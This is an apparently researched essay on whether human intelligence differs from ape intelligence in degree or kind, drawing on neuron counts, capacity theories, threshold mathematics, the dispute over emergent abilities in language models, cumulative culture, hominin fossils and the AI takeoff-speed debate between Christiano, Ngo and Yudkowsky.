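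The counts also don't identify a threshold for general intelligence. By Herculano-Houzel's estimate, gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas, yet only the second increase led to a species that developed algebra and built submarines. Healthy adults in the Danish study differed by more than a factor of two in cortical neurons, and nothing suggests that those at the bottom of the range were unable to learn new domains. A cut-off low enough to include them all would also include the porpoise, if the count of 15 billion is correct.

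Herculano-Houzel suggests why tripling an already large brain might achieve much more than tripling a small one. Neurons work in combination, so cognitive ability could grow exponentially with their number, and there might be a threshold effect once a brain reaches some critical capacity for processing information. This would explain how humans could achieve so much with an ordinary primate brain, but counting more neurons will not test the hypothesis, because it concerns what neurons can do together.

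## How a larger capacity can produce a difference in kind

To explain the human record by a critical capacity for processing information, one has to show how more capacity can let an animal do something it could not do at all before. Cantlon and Piantadosi try to show this with their theory that evolution mainly increased humans' information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They propose that apes have the same basic mental equipment as people but too little capacity to learn the rules that people learn.

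### One change instead of many

Cantlon and Piantadosi use the term "silver bullet" for theories that trace human intelligence to a single special adaptation, such as one for grammar or one for understanding other minds. Each theory explains its own domain better than others, since an inborn gift for grammar would do little for toolmaking. A theory could cover every domain by adding a separate adaptation for each, but it could then explain any ability after the fact and would predict little. Children also have to learn mathematics, technology and the words of their language. Greater capacity would help with all of these because they depend on memory, attention and learning. It is therefore a candidate for the shared advantage that Yudkowsky infers from the range of human achievements.

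The theory makes three predictions. Other primates should have some success at almost every task that people have called uniquely human. Humans should do measurably better on basic tests of learning and memory, even those unrelated to language or social life. And a modest increase in capacity should sometimes produce a new ability.

The partial successes of apes and crows fit the first prediction, but they also fit theories that animals pass these tests by simpler means. For the second prediction, Cantlon and Piantadosi add memory experiments to the evidence on learning speed. When subjects are tested on recognising an item from a recent series, memories fade about three times as fast in pigeons as in monkeys, and three times as fast in monkeys as in humans. Baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000 pictures. People can learn 2,500 in about five hours, and researchers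 estimate that they could retain more than 200,000, about 50 times as many as baboons. That estimate is an extrapolation, but the difference in learning speed is large enough to matter without it.

Reversal learning illustrates the third prediction. An animal learns that object A hides food and object B does not, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches which one hides the food. Apes appear to learn a general rule of switching whenever the old choice stops yielding food. Prosimians, the group that includes lemurs, seem to learn each reversal from scratch. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this difference to capacity. But apes and prosimians also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that capacity alone is responsible. Cantlon and Piantadosi therefore turn to a model in which only capacity varies.

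### Why a short memory hides patterns

The learner in this model remembers a string of letters and searches for a program (a set of instructions) that would produce it. The learner has a few built-in operations, including *pair*, which joins two things, and *repeat*. If it finds a program shorter than the string, it has found a pattern and can use the pattern to continue the string. If there is no such program, it can only memorise the letters.

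One program for abbabbabb is

repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

The inner *pair* makes bb, the outer one puts an a in front to make abb, and *repeat* writes the result three times. Changing the 3 to 100 would produce 300 letters.

To see why memory matters, count each operation, letter and number as one symbol. This program has seven symbols and the string has nine letters, so the program is shorter. A learner that remembered only the first six letters, abbabb, would need the same program with a 2 in place of the 3. That is still seven symbols, one more than the string itself, so the learner would do better to memorise the letters. The same count for some other strings gives:

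| String remembered | Letters | Program | Symbols | Program shorter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 3 | repeat(a, 3) | 3 | No |
| aaaa | 4 | repeat(a, 4) | 3 | Yes |
| abab | 4 | repeat(pair(a, b), 2) | 5 | No |
| ababab | 6 | repeat(pair(a, b), 3) | 5 | Yes |
| abbabb | 6 | repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 2) | 7 | No |
| abbabbabb | 9 | repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3) | 7 | Yes |

Cantlon and Piantadosi used a fuller version with more operations, such as reversal, alternation and recursion, and compared every possible string with the shortest program that produces it. Short strings generally had no program shorter than themselves. Patterns became detectable only once the learner could use more than four or five items. With less memory than that, even a learner that never overlooked a program would find almost no structure in the world. If its memory grew one item at a time and its operations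 stayed the same, it would still go from finding almost no rules to finding some.

Many abilities that interest psychologists also involve at least four items. An analogy such as "bird is to nest as dog is to doghouse" has four terms. A learner that hears only AB can't tell whether the rule is to repeat AB or to nest one AB inside another, and needs to hear at least ABAB or AABB to find out. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that children become able to handle rules across four items between the ages of three and five. They also cite a scheme that puts the ability to understand relations among four things at age eleven, so the timing depends heavily on the task.

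A learner with a short memory can do a little more than the model implies. It could predict abbabbabb perfectly by remembering two letters at a time and learning three associations: b comes after ab, a comes after bb, and b comes after ba. These associations would be useless if the string changed to cddcddcdd, whereas a learner with the program would only have to substitute the new letters. A short memory therefore impairs transfer most, and apes also tend to do badly at transfer.

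The cut-off of four or five items doesn't clearly separate chimpanzees from humans either. Most chimpanzees were within the human range with five numerals, but they could track fewer than four cards in the matching game. Practice may explain the difference between the two results, and recalling a familiar kind of list is probably easier than holding new items in mind while looking for a rule. In that case, no single laboratory measure corresponds to the "memory" in the model.

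Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to theorems about computers. A computer can recognise some patterns, such as any number of a's followed by any number of b's, with a fixed number of internal states. To recognise others, such as matching brackets, it needs a count that can grow. A computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the input, can recognise only patterns of the first kind. Allowing a standard theoretical computer sufficiently more memory for inputs of a given length lets it solve problems it otherwise couldn't, whereas giving it a second tape to write on does not.

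These theorems prove that a difference in the amount of memory can become a difference in what a machine can do. They don't separate one species from another, because they concern memory that grows with the input, and no brain gets larger when a sentence gets longer. People already have trouble with two levels of nesting, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". Strictly speaking, humans and chimpanzees both have limited memory in the theorems' sense, and humans just get further before they fail.

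### Chain reactions and ten-step tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the general idea with nuclear physics in If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* A neutron splits an atom, which releases further neutrons that may split further atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in the present generation. Starting from a single neutron, the generations contain 1, *k*, *k*², *k*³ and so on. If *T* is the total, everything after the first neutron adds up to *k* times *T*, so

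T = 1 + kT, and therefore T = 1/(1 − k)

as long as *k* is below 1. This is the series from the discussion of Ruthenis's essay, with totals of 2 for a *k* of 0.5 and 10 for 0.9. A *k* of 0.99 gives 100, and at 1 or above the sum has no limit, although a real reaction eventually runs out of fuel.

Two reactions with factors of 0.99 and 1.01 look much the same at first. After ten generations, they have about 0.9 and 1.1 neutrons for each one they started with. After a thousand, the weaker reaction has practically died out, and the stronger one has about 21,000 neutrons for each original one. The neutrons behave the same way in both reactions. This is a threshold effect, a large change in outcome caused by a small, continuous change in an underlying quantity.

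Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this happened in human evolution, but they don't claim to know what crossed the threshold. The mathematics of chain reactions applies only to something that multiplies, and memory doesn't create more memory. Ideas might multiply, if each idea a person learned made it possible to learn more than one other, and so might knowledge that people pass on to one another.

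*If Anyone Builds It* also suggests that humans may have needed a mixture of abilities, each of which had to be good enough before the whole would work. This is a different kind of threshold effect, one that doesn't require anything to multiply. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of completing the task is *p*¹⁰.

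| Success per step | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A pass-or-fail score can make steady improvement look like a jump. Consider a learner whose average score on ten-step problems, with one mark for each correct step, rises from 8 to 9.9, or by about a quarter. If only perfect work passes, the same learner goes from failing nearly nine times in ten to passing nine times in ten. A learner who gets half the steps right will almost certainly fail all of twenty such problems, and an examiner who counts only passes may conclude that the ability is completely absent.

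The success curve for the ten-step task is steep but smooth, with no threshold like the chain reaction's. The pass-or-fail score still measures a real difference, because a boat built with nine of the ten steps done correctly may sink. Much of what distinguishes humans from chimpanzees is the ability to complete long tasks in which partial success is worth little.

The effect is stronger for longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of language models, considers how long a task can be before the chance of completing it falls to one half. With the same assumptions, the answer is about 7 steps if *p* is 0.9, 69 if it is 0.99 and 693 if it is 0.999. Real language models depart from the formula because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. The same is surely true of apes and people. Still, a species slightly less reliable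 than humans at each step would do almost as well on one-step problems and much worse on long ones, which is roughly the pattern in the apes' results.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers can build language models in a wide range of sizes, which they can't do with chimpanzee brains. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one arithmetic test, which included adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), at which point scores rose sharply.

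One example resembles the dispute about apes. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context. Its developers suggested that its design or training method might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design, later beat chance. At least in that case, the earlier failure was apparently due to insufficient scale rather than a missing mechanism.

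Wei and colleagues warned that giving credit only for perfect answers could hide gradual progress. On six tasks they checked, among small models that scored near chance, the larger ones assigned more probability to the right answers. But scores also jumped on tests where the model only had to choose between options, so they considered all-or-nothing scoring at best an incomplete explanation.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this explained most of the evidence. If a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability *p*, its probability of getting all *L* symbols right is about *p* to the power *L*, as in the ten-step task. The expected number of wrong symbols is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls steadily as *p* rises. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many corrections each answer needed, the jumps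 disappeared. Larger tests also showed that the small models had been slightly better than chance.

Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a jump deliberately. They trained networks to reconstruct images, and the errors shrank steadily as the networks got larger. The jump appeared when they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off. They claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the scoring, but did not rule out that language models could have such abilities.

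Later work has supported parts of both positions. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that counting corrections is a strange way to grade arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 needs only one correction but is wrong by 7,000. They also describe a 2024 study by Du and colleagues in which jumps persisted under two continuous scores. However, Sun and Wang compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks in 2025 and found uneven but continuous changes, with no sharp transition on any of them.

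Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how the same ability can seem sudden in one study and gradual in another. They trained hundreds of small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in random features of their training, such as their starting values. At many sizes, the models fell into two distinct groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

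The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Those with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. Most models, however, succeeded only at sizes well above the minimum. If brains are at all similar, a few members of a species might be able to learn a rule even if their brains are much smaller than most members would need, which is a reason for caution about generalizing from single animals such as Kanzi.

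*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a similar middle position, that scoring or a mixture of tasks partly explains many of the jumps and that others are real transitions. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that the shape of a curve can't settle whether an ability is emergent, and that a researcher would have to find a new and simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. This is close to Macphail's test for a difference in kind, and most of the abilities on the 2022 list have never been tested this way.

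Cantlon and Piantadosi cite language models in support of their theory, though they acknowledge the dispute. They also note that in chess, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods with more computing power overtook programs that experts had tailored to each domain. These examples are good evidence that increasing a general resource can produce a wide range of abilities. They are weaker evidence about brain size, because larger language models have usually also had more training. The examples also can't show which route evolution took.

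### Is more capacity enough?

A general increase in capacity should help with every kind of task, and it isn't obvious why evolution would have spread the increase so evenly across the mind. Two-and-a-half-year-old children also beat chimpanzees on social tasks but only equal them on physical ones, which an even increase would not suggest. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that learning from others takes more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to follow someone else's pace. They also argue that improving one part of the mind helps little unless other parts can take in what it produces, so evolution would have had reason to expand them together.

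The best evidence offered for a shared resource comes from children aged three to five. A measure of how many relations the children could handle, based on tasks unrelated to other minds, accounted for 80 percent of the age-related variation in their understanding of false beliefs. The result is striking, but many things improve together between those ages.

Cantlon and Piantadosi allow that capacity may differ between levels of processing and kinds of content, so two species might be equal at handling simple visual features but unequal at recognising objects. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can always explain an uneven result by saying that capacity is uneven too. Only an independent measure of capacity would prevent this. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest measuring how well an animal predicts the next item in an unfamiliar sequence, or comparing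 how fast it learns with its error rate once it has stopped improving, which helps to separate ability from motivation. Nobody yet has a single number for the capacity of a whole mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled human capacity, but the estimate for remembering pictures is a factor of 50.

Animals with very large numbers of neurons, such as elephants and porpoises, haven't developed algebra, which is another difficulty for the theory. However, most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum. Elephants and dolphins also rank with apes on tests of resisting a habitual response, so their large brains may bring some general benefit. Cantlon and Piantadosi can also reply that capacity depends on how quickly information moves between systems, which a neuron count doesn't measure. Crows, whose small brains are densely packed with neurons, fit the theory well.

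Density is a less convincing explanation for humans. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute greater human capacity to denser neurons in the cortex, but human brains follow the ordinary primate scaling rule, and neurons at the front of the cortex are further apart than in other apes. The theory would be stronger if it relied on the total number of cortical neurons and their connections. The porpoise would still be a problem for the claim that a large number of neurons is enough in any kind of brain, but less of a problem for the narrower claim that enlarging the brain of a chimpanzee, which already has hands and a social life, would be enough.

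Penn and colleagues would say that extra memory doesn't supply a way to represent roles. Someone can remember a ten-digit phone number without knowing how the digits are related. The rule-learning model doesn't resolve this objection, because its learner starts with *pair*, *repeat* and operations for recursion and logic. The model shows that such a learner needs enough memory to use its operations, but not that chimpanzees have those operations.

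Cantlon and Piantadosi therefore rely on experiments. In one, American adults and children, Indigenous Amazonian adults and macaques learned sequences of symbols that fitted either a simple order or a nested structure. The humans tended to apply the nested structure to new combinations. The macaques did so only after extra training, and crows later did at least as well as the macaques. Children with better working memory were more likely to use the nested structure. Capacity also matters in adults, who shift from matching relations to matching objects when a second task occupies their memory.

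These results make it likely that capacity is necessary for human reasoning about relations. They are less decisive about whether it is sufficient because, as Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge, animals can often process such sequences by simpler methods. A better test would be to minimise the memory load, for example by keeping every item in view, and see whether untrained apes can then apply a rule about roles to new objects. Success would favour the capacity theory, while continued failure would favour Penn and colleagues' explanation.

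### A gap without a sharp line

If the capacity theory is right, humans differ from apes in both degree and kind. Humans inherit more of a resource that apes also have, which is a difference in degree by Macphail's definition. They use it to learn rules and procedures that apes never acquire, and this is a difference in kind because these are mechanisms that only humans have.

The threshold definition would then describe a real difference, because the gap between building submarines and not building them is just as large when its cause varies smoothly. But the cause would provide no natural place to draw the line, since each rule has its own threshold and a mind can be past some and short of others. By the simple count used above, a learner needs to remember four letters to benefit from the rule for aaaa, six for ababab and nine for abbabbabb.

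A runaway process would provide a single natural dividing line, at the point where *k* reaches 1. But if knowledge multiplied by passing between people, *k* would depend on the number of people and how well they taught one another, as well as on their brains. An examiner therefore could not tell which side of the line a mind was on by testing it alone.

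## Why the gap opened quickly: language, culture, selection and extinct relatives

If knowledge multiplies as people pass it on, human achievements could have grown enormously while human brains stayed much the same. The dates of fossils and artefacts suggest this happened over at least the last 40,000 years.

### Large brains, then a long wait

Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, compiled skull volumes for 193 fossil hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. For several million years the volumes stayed close to 500 millilitres or below, not much more than a great ape's. Weber fitted straight lines to the data and used a computer to find the dates at which the slope changed. The slope changed about 2.1 million years ago, when volumes began to climb, and again about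 113,000 years ago, though the second date could easily be wrong by 60,000 years. Early and middle members of our genus, *Homo*, average 1,012 millilitres. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* from before 10,000 years ago together average 1,443 millilitres, a little more than people today.

| Approximate date | Development |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | Simple stone tools |
| 2.1 million years ago | Skull volumes begin to climb |
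| 1.8 to 1.7 million years ago | Symmetrical hand axes |
| 1.6 to 1.5 million years ago | Occasional use of fire, on disputed evidence |
| 300,000 to 200,000 years ago | Early *Homo sapiens*, wooden spears, regular use of fire |
| 43,000 to 34,000 years ago | Rows of engraved signs in German caves |
| 3500 to 3000 BC | Protocuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia |
| From about AD 1760 | Industry |

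Weber concludes that brains and culture have advanced together for about two million years. The record broadly fits this, but Weber acknowledges that nobody has a unit for measuring how complex a culture is. Two things that both increase over time will appear to move together whether or not one drives the other. The match is also poor at both ends of the table, since simple stone tools came hundreds of thousands of years before brains grew, and writing came tens of thousands of years after skulls had reached their modern size.

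Gradual change can also look like a leap when the evidence lacks detail. Weber imagines an archaeologist 40,000 years from now who digs up the last century's progress in computing and genetics and mistakes it for a single jump, though it took countless small steps. The earliest examples rarely survive, so tools, fire and signs probably all began earlier and more gradually than the table suggests.

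The engraved signs are the best evidence of what people with modern brains were doing long before writing. Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026), in *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, studied 260 objects from caves in south-western Germany, including tools, flutes, ornaments and ivory figurines, many of which carry rows of lines, dots and crosses. They measured how varied the signs in each row were and how often a sign repeated, then gave these measurements to two kinds of classification program. The programs generally could not tell the cave signs from the earliest protocuneiform, but they separated the cave signs from modern writing almost perfectly.

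The signs were not writing in the strict sense, because nobody could have recovered spoken words from them. They repeat the same mark over and over, which real scripts seldom do. Two systems can also share these statistics but serve different purposes. But figurines carried about 15 percent more information per sign than tools did, so the carvers apparently chose signs to suit the object.

Bentz and Dutkiewicz found no clear trend in the information density of cave signs over roughly 10,000 years. By contrast, the typical protocuneiform sequence in Mesopotamia grew from 7 signs to 17 within about 500 years, and the signs became more varied. This difference in pace is hard to attribute to differences in their brains, though the comparison is loose because the two peoples may have used signs for different things.

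### The cultural account

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that people survive mainly by using knowledge that none of them could have worked out alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861 while living largely on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless properly prepared. The local Yandruwandha people knew how to make it safe. The explorers were presumably as clever as the Yandruwandha, but they had not grown up learning how to live there.

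Researchers call this kind of inheritance cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what one individual could invent. In a review of his own work, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2018) credits it with humanity's complex technologies, symbols and institutions. He thinks a biological change in social abilities made it possible. Tomasello and Rakoczy (2003), in *What makes human cognition unique?*, place the crucial step at about age one, when infants begin to understand other people as agents with intentions. That lets them learn from others and share goals with them. They regard the understanding of beliefs, which appears at around four, as a second step.

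Tomasello and Rakoczy also suggest that if a child somehow survived alone on a desert island from birth to adulthood, that adult's cognitive skills might not differ very much from those of other great apes.

No ethical experiment could test this. The nearest cases are children who grew up with almost no human contact, but most of them had suffered neglect or abuse, which could have damaged their minds in other ways. A better clue comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children with no common language created a new sign language after schools brought them together from the late 1970s. Unlike the island children, they had grown up in human households, but nobody had taught them the new language. One child alone might not have managed this, and no group of apes has done anything similar.

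The usual reply to the island story is that if culture made the difference, an ape raised among people should turn out much like a child. Apes in human homes and laboratories do learn to use symbols and to point at things they want, so upbringing clearly matters to them too. But none has learned language, or much else, as a child does. The bonobo whose sentences stopped getting longer had similar experience of language to the child who overtook him.

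The two arguments are compatible. A human brain may achieve little without culture, and an ape's brain gains little from it. If both the brain and culture are necessary, the gap cannot be divided into a share for each, just as a rectangle's area cannot be divided between its width and its height. But the initial difference between an infant human and an infant chimpanzee cannot have been culture, because neither had any yet.

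### Inherited equipment or learned gadgets

*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* (Buskell, 2020) describes the theory of Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, that early humans needed only slight changes to an ape-like mind to begin relying more on one another. In her account, cultural practices then built new mental mechanisms, which she calls cognitive gadgets, and groups with better gadgets did better. She counts imitation, language and the understanding of other minds as gadgets, but Tomasello regards at least imitation as a biological adaptation.

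Imitation has been a test case for Heyes's view. A 1977 experiment seemed to show newborns copying adults who stuck out their tongues, which would mean that imitation is inborn. A larger study in 2016 found that newborns were just as likely to stick out their tongues when the adult did something else. That removes one argument for inborn imitation, but it doesn't prove Heyes right, because adaptations can also appear well after birth, as walking does at about a year. Researchers also can't settle the question by comparing children who have culture with children who don't, because every human society has it.

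Buskell gives an example of how culture can install a mental mechanism. Children in some Asian countries spend years learning arithmetic on an abacus, a frame of sliding beads, until they can calculate by moving imaginary beads instead. Priyanshi Somani, who won the 2010 Mental Calculation World Cup, had under three minutes in one event to solve ten problems, each a sum of ten ten-digit numbers. People who learned arithmetic on paper use different procedures.

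Macphail's definition arguably implies that someone who has learned to use a mental abacus differs in kind from someone who hasn't, though nobody thinks they are different sorts of creature. Adult humans could therefore differ in kind from adult chimpanzees largely because of what they have learned, provided that humans inherit whatever makes such learning possible.

The cultural account does not easily explain why only humans took this route. Tomasello's theory dates the change to as late as 400,000 years ago, when human ancestors came to depend on cooperating to get food. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, review findings that count against the theory, including some on imitation, helpfulness and cumulative culture. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* raises a more basic problem.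 Natural selection cannot favor a trait for its future benefits, so the benefits of cooperation to people today cannot explain why their ancestors became more cooperative and the ancestors of chimpanzees did not.

Culture could also have made individuals less clever. Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, points out the paradox that someone who can copy a solution has less need to find one. An orangutan researcher writing in Scientific American argues the opposite, that animals that learn from one another tend to be intelligent. Both effects may be real. Cumulative culture needs at least some individuals who can improve on what they were taught, because a population that only made perfect copies would never add anything new.

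### How knowledge accumulates

Small differences in how well people copy can have large effects on what a group knows. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives an example in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), drawing on work by Lewis and Laland. If a skill passes from one person to the next and each learner gets it right with probability *p*, the average number of people who hold the skill before somebody fails is 1/(1 − *p*), the same formula as for the chain reaction. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the error rate and doubles this average from 10 to 20. The skill then lasts twice as long, which gives people twice as much time in which they might improve it.

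Experts often have more than one pupil. If half of all learners master a difficult craft and each expert teaches one person, the number of experts halves every generation and the craft soon disappears. If each expert teaches three equally able people, the number grows by half. A group could therefore begin to keep difficult skills it used to lose because people met more often or lived longer, with no change in their brains.

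A commenter on Ngo's essay objects that this doesn't imply a sudden jump in culture as a whole. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so different skills would become sustainable at different times, and the total number of skills could rise smoothly. Ngo replies that accurate copying matters more when some skills depend on others, since a group that keeps forgetting how to make rope will never develop nets or rigging.

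Language improves copying, and it also carries information that no learner could get by watching. Anyone can see a cook soaking a root, but only words or something like them can convey that the root must soak for three days and that someone died after eating one soaked for a single day. Writing can carry such information between people who never meet.

Researchers still disagree about where language came from. Noam Chomsky and his followers argue that children must be born knowing the basic principles of grammar, because they hear too little speech to work them out. Tomasello thinks language is too complicated to be inborn in this way, and says in Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* that it "couldn't have evolved like the opposable thumb". Genes certainly contribute. Members of one British family with a defect in the FOXP2 gene have trouble with articulation,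 grammar and learning sequences. But researchers disagree about whether the gene matters mainly for moving the mouth or for learning sequences in general, so it is poor evidence for an inborn grammar.

Population size matters as well as language. Buskell describes how a larger group gives learners more experts to choose from and can support more tools, which people can combine. The number of possible combinations rises faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Better tools also bring in more food, which supports more people.

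Henrich has argued that the reverse happened in Tasmania, where rising seas cut off a small population more than 10,000 years ago and the range of tools seems to have shrunk. His critics think the Tasmanians may simply have adapted to a different climate and diet. The case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of population size, though the general mechanism doesn't depend on Tasmania.

### People before civilisation

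Yudkowsky and Soares tie human-level intelligence to technological civilisation. If achievement is the test, the person who carved a mammoth out of ivory 40,000 years ago fails it, because they lived before writing and metal smelting.

Accepting this result would be very odd. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians settled their continent about 50,000 years ago, long before anyone wrote or smelted metal, and their descendants learn physics and engineering like everyone else. Either the ability to learn such subjects evolved separately on several continents, which is hard to believe, or people already had it before they spread across the world. A test of achievement would therefore measure when a society made its inventions rather than the ability that made them possible.

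This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's point that *Homo erectus* left no failed nuclear reactors. *Homo sapiens* left none either until the twentieth century, so the absence of a technology is weak evidence about what members of a species could learn. The case against *Homo erectus* has to rest on other evidence, such as the very slow change in its tools over more than a million years.

The definition works better if it refers to what a species could build, given enough individuals, time and accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees still fall short, because their line has had as much time as ours and has accumulated very little knowledge. But nobody can check what an extinct species could have built. We don't know, for example, whether a *Homo erectus* child could have learned to read.

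### The missing relatives

In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a reply to Penn and colleagues, the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf argues that the apparent break between human and animal minds exists because all our close relatives have died out. (An autapomorphy is a trait found in only one branch of a family tree.) He agrees that psychologists should identify which abilities are unique to humans, but thinks it is premature to reduce them to a single ability.

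Skull volumes support him on the middle of the range. If every hominin were still alive, their skull volumes would run from below 400 millilitres to above 1,500 without any large break. Their behaviour would probably form a series too. Neanderthals left regular cuts on raven and hyena bones between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, and Bentz and Dutkiewicz report that some of these may have recorded numbers. People living alongside Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* would find it much harder to say where human intelligence began.

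Brain size would not rise steadily across the series. *Paranthropus*, a side branch with massive jaws, kept a small brain until about 1.4 million years ago, well after the brains of *Homo* had begun to grow. Weber also left two small-brained species, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*, out of the main analysis as side branches, but including them barely changed the results.

But extinction cannot explain why humans and chimpanzees are so far apart. If *Homo erectus* were alive today, people would still write and build submarines, and chimpanzees would still do neither. The species that linked chimpanzees to gorillas and orangutans are also extinct, and those lines separated even earlier than the human and chimpanzee lines did, yet nobody sees a comparable gap between their minds. Losing the intermediate species makes a gap look sharp only if the surviving species differ greatly.

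The extinction of intermediate species also has no bearing on whether humans and chimpanzees differ in kind. Many small steps can lead from animals without a mechanism to animals with it, as happened with eyes. If the intermediate species were still alive, we could see how the mechanism arose, and we might find that there were several mechanisms.

### Was evolution selecting for technology?

People who study AI have argued about the speed of human evolution because they want to know whether AI might improve as abruptly. A takeoff is a rapid rise in AI ability from roughly human level to far beyond it. Humans seem to be a precedent, since they evolved in a few million years, a short time by evolutionary standards, with only a modest change in brain size.

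Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, challenged this precedent in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture, so it would not be surprising if a simple change could make a chimpanzee much better at technology. Once these abilities became advantageous, they could improve quickly. The online entry *Changing selection pressures argument* notes that Ngo gave the argument its name in 2020.

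He adds that selection acts mainly on individuals. Shared knowledge makes a group powerful, but the person who passes it on gains very little. A trait could therefore be very valuable to a species in the long run and still hardly affect which of its members have more children.

A commenter on Ngo's essay compares this to a student who spends years on physics and then takes up abstract algebra. The student improves at algebra very quickly because of all that practice with mathematics. Someone who measured only algebra would see a sudden jump, even though the student's progress in physics, the subject they had been working on, was gradual.

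According to Christiano, AI developers are in a different position because they want useful systems at every stage. If a simple change made their systems much more useful, they would adopt it as soon as it worked at all, while the systems were still weak, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. He calls this a "slow takeoff", but he means only that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubles in one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

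Ngo finds the argument plausible but far from conclusive, and divides it into two claims. One, which Ngo gives a 50 percent chance, is that fairly simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. If culture is worth little to an animal until its memory and social skills are nearly human, the jump came from the nature of intelligence and not from simple improvements that evolution had missed. Chimpanzees sometimes help one another at a cost to themselves, which suggests that selection can favour behaviour that benefits others. If a little more culture would have been even more useful to them, it is puzzling that they never developed it.

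The other claim is that AI developers will keep finding and using every simple change that brings a large gain. Ngo gives this only a 30 percent chance of being true. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Computing power keeps growing while an idea is neglected, so discovering it later could have a much larger effect than discovering it earlier. Developers also train their systems on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over, so they may miss what matters for a similar reason to evolution.

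If Christiano's argument needs both claims and they are independent, Ngo's figures give a 15 percent chance that both are true. A commenter asks why Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answers that after several layers of argument, people lose confidence that they are still asking the right question. This answer is sensible, and the percentages are best read as a guide to which claim Ngo doubts more.

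*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises another objection to the argument. Evolution and the usual methods of training AI both take small steps in whichever direction brings the most immediate improvement. A hill-climber who always takes the steepest path is more likely to meet a cliff than one who wanders, so gains in intelligence might be more sudden under direct selection for it than under selection for something else. This shows that direct selection doesn't guarantee smooth progress, but not that sudden jumps exist. A commenter replies that if selection for intelligence began late, progress since then may have been continuous and merely quick.

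In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that progress would look somewhat different if somebody were selecting for generality. But he thought Christiano had only found a reason why AI might differ from evolution and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress. Yudkowsky thought the important fact was how many abilities arrived together. Selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people produced brains that could later handle nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Because evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, he concluded that some fairly small change must turn a mind suited to a chimpanzee's problems into one that can learn almost anything, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

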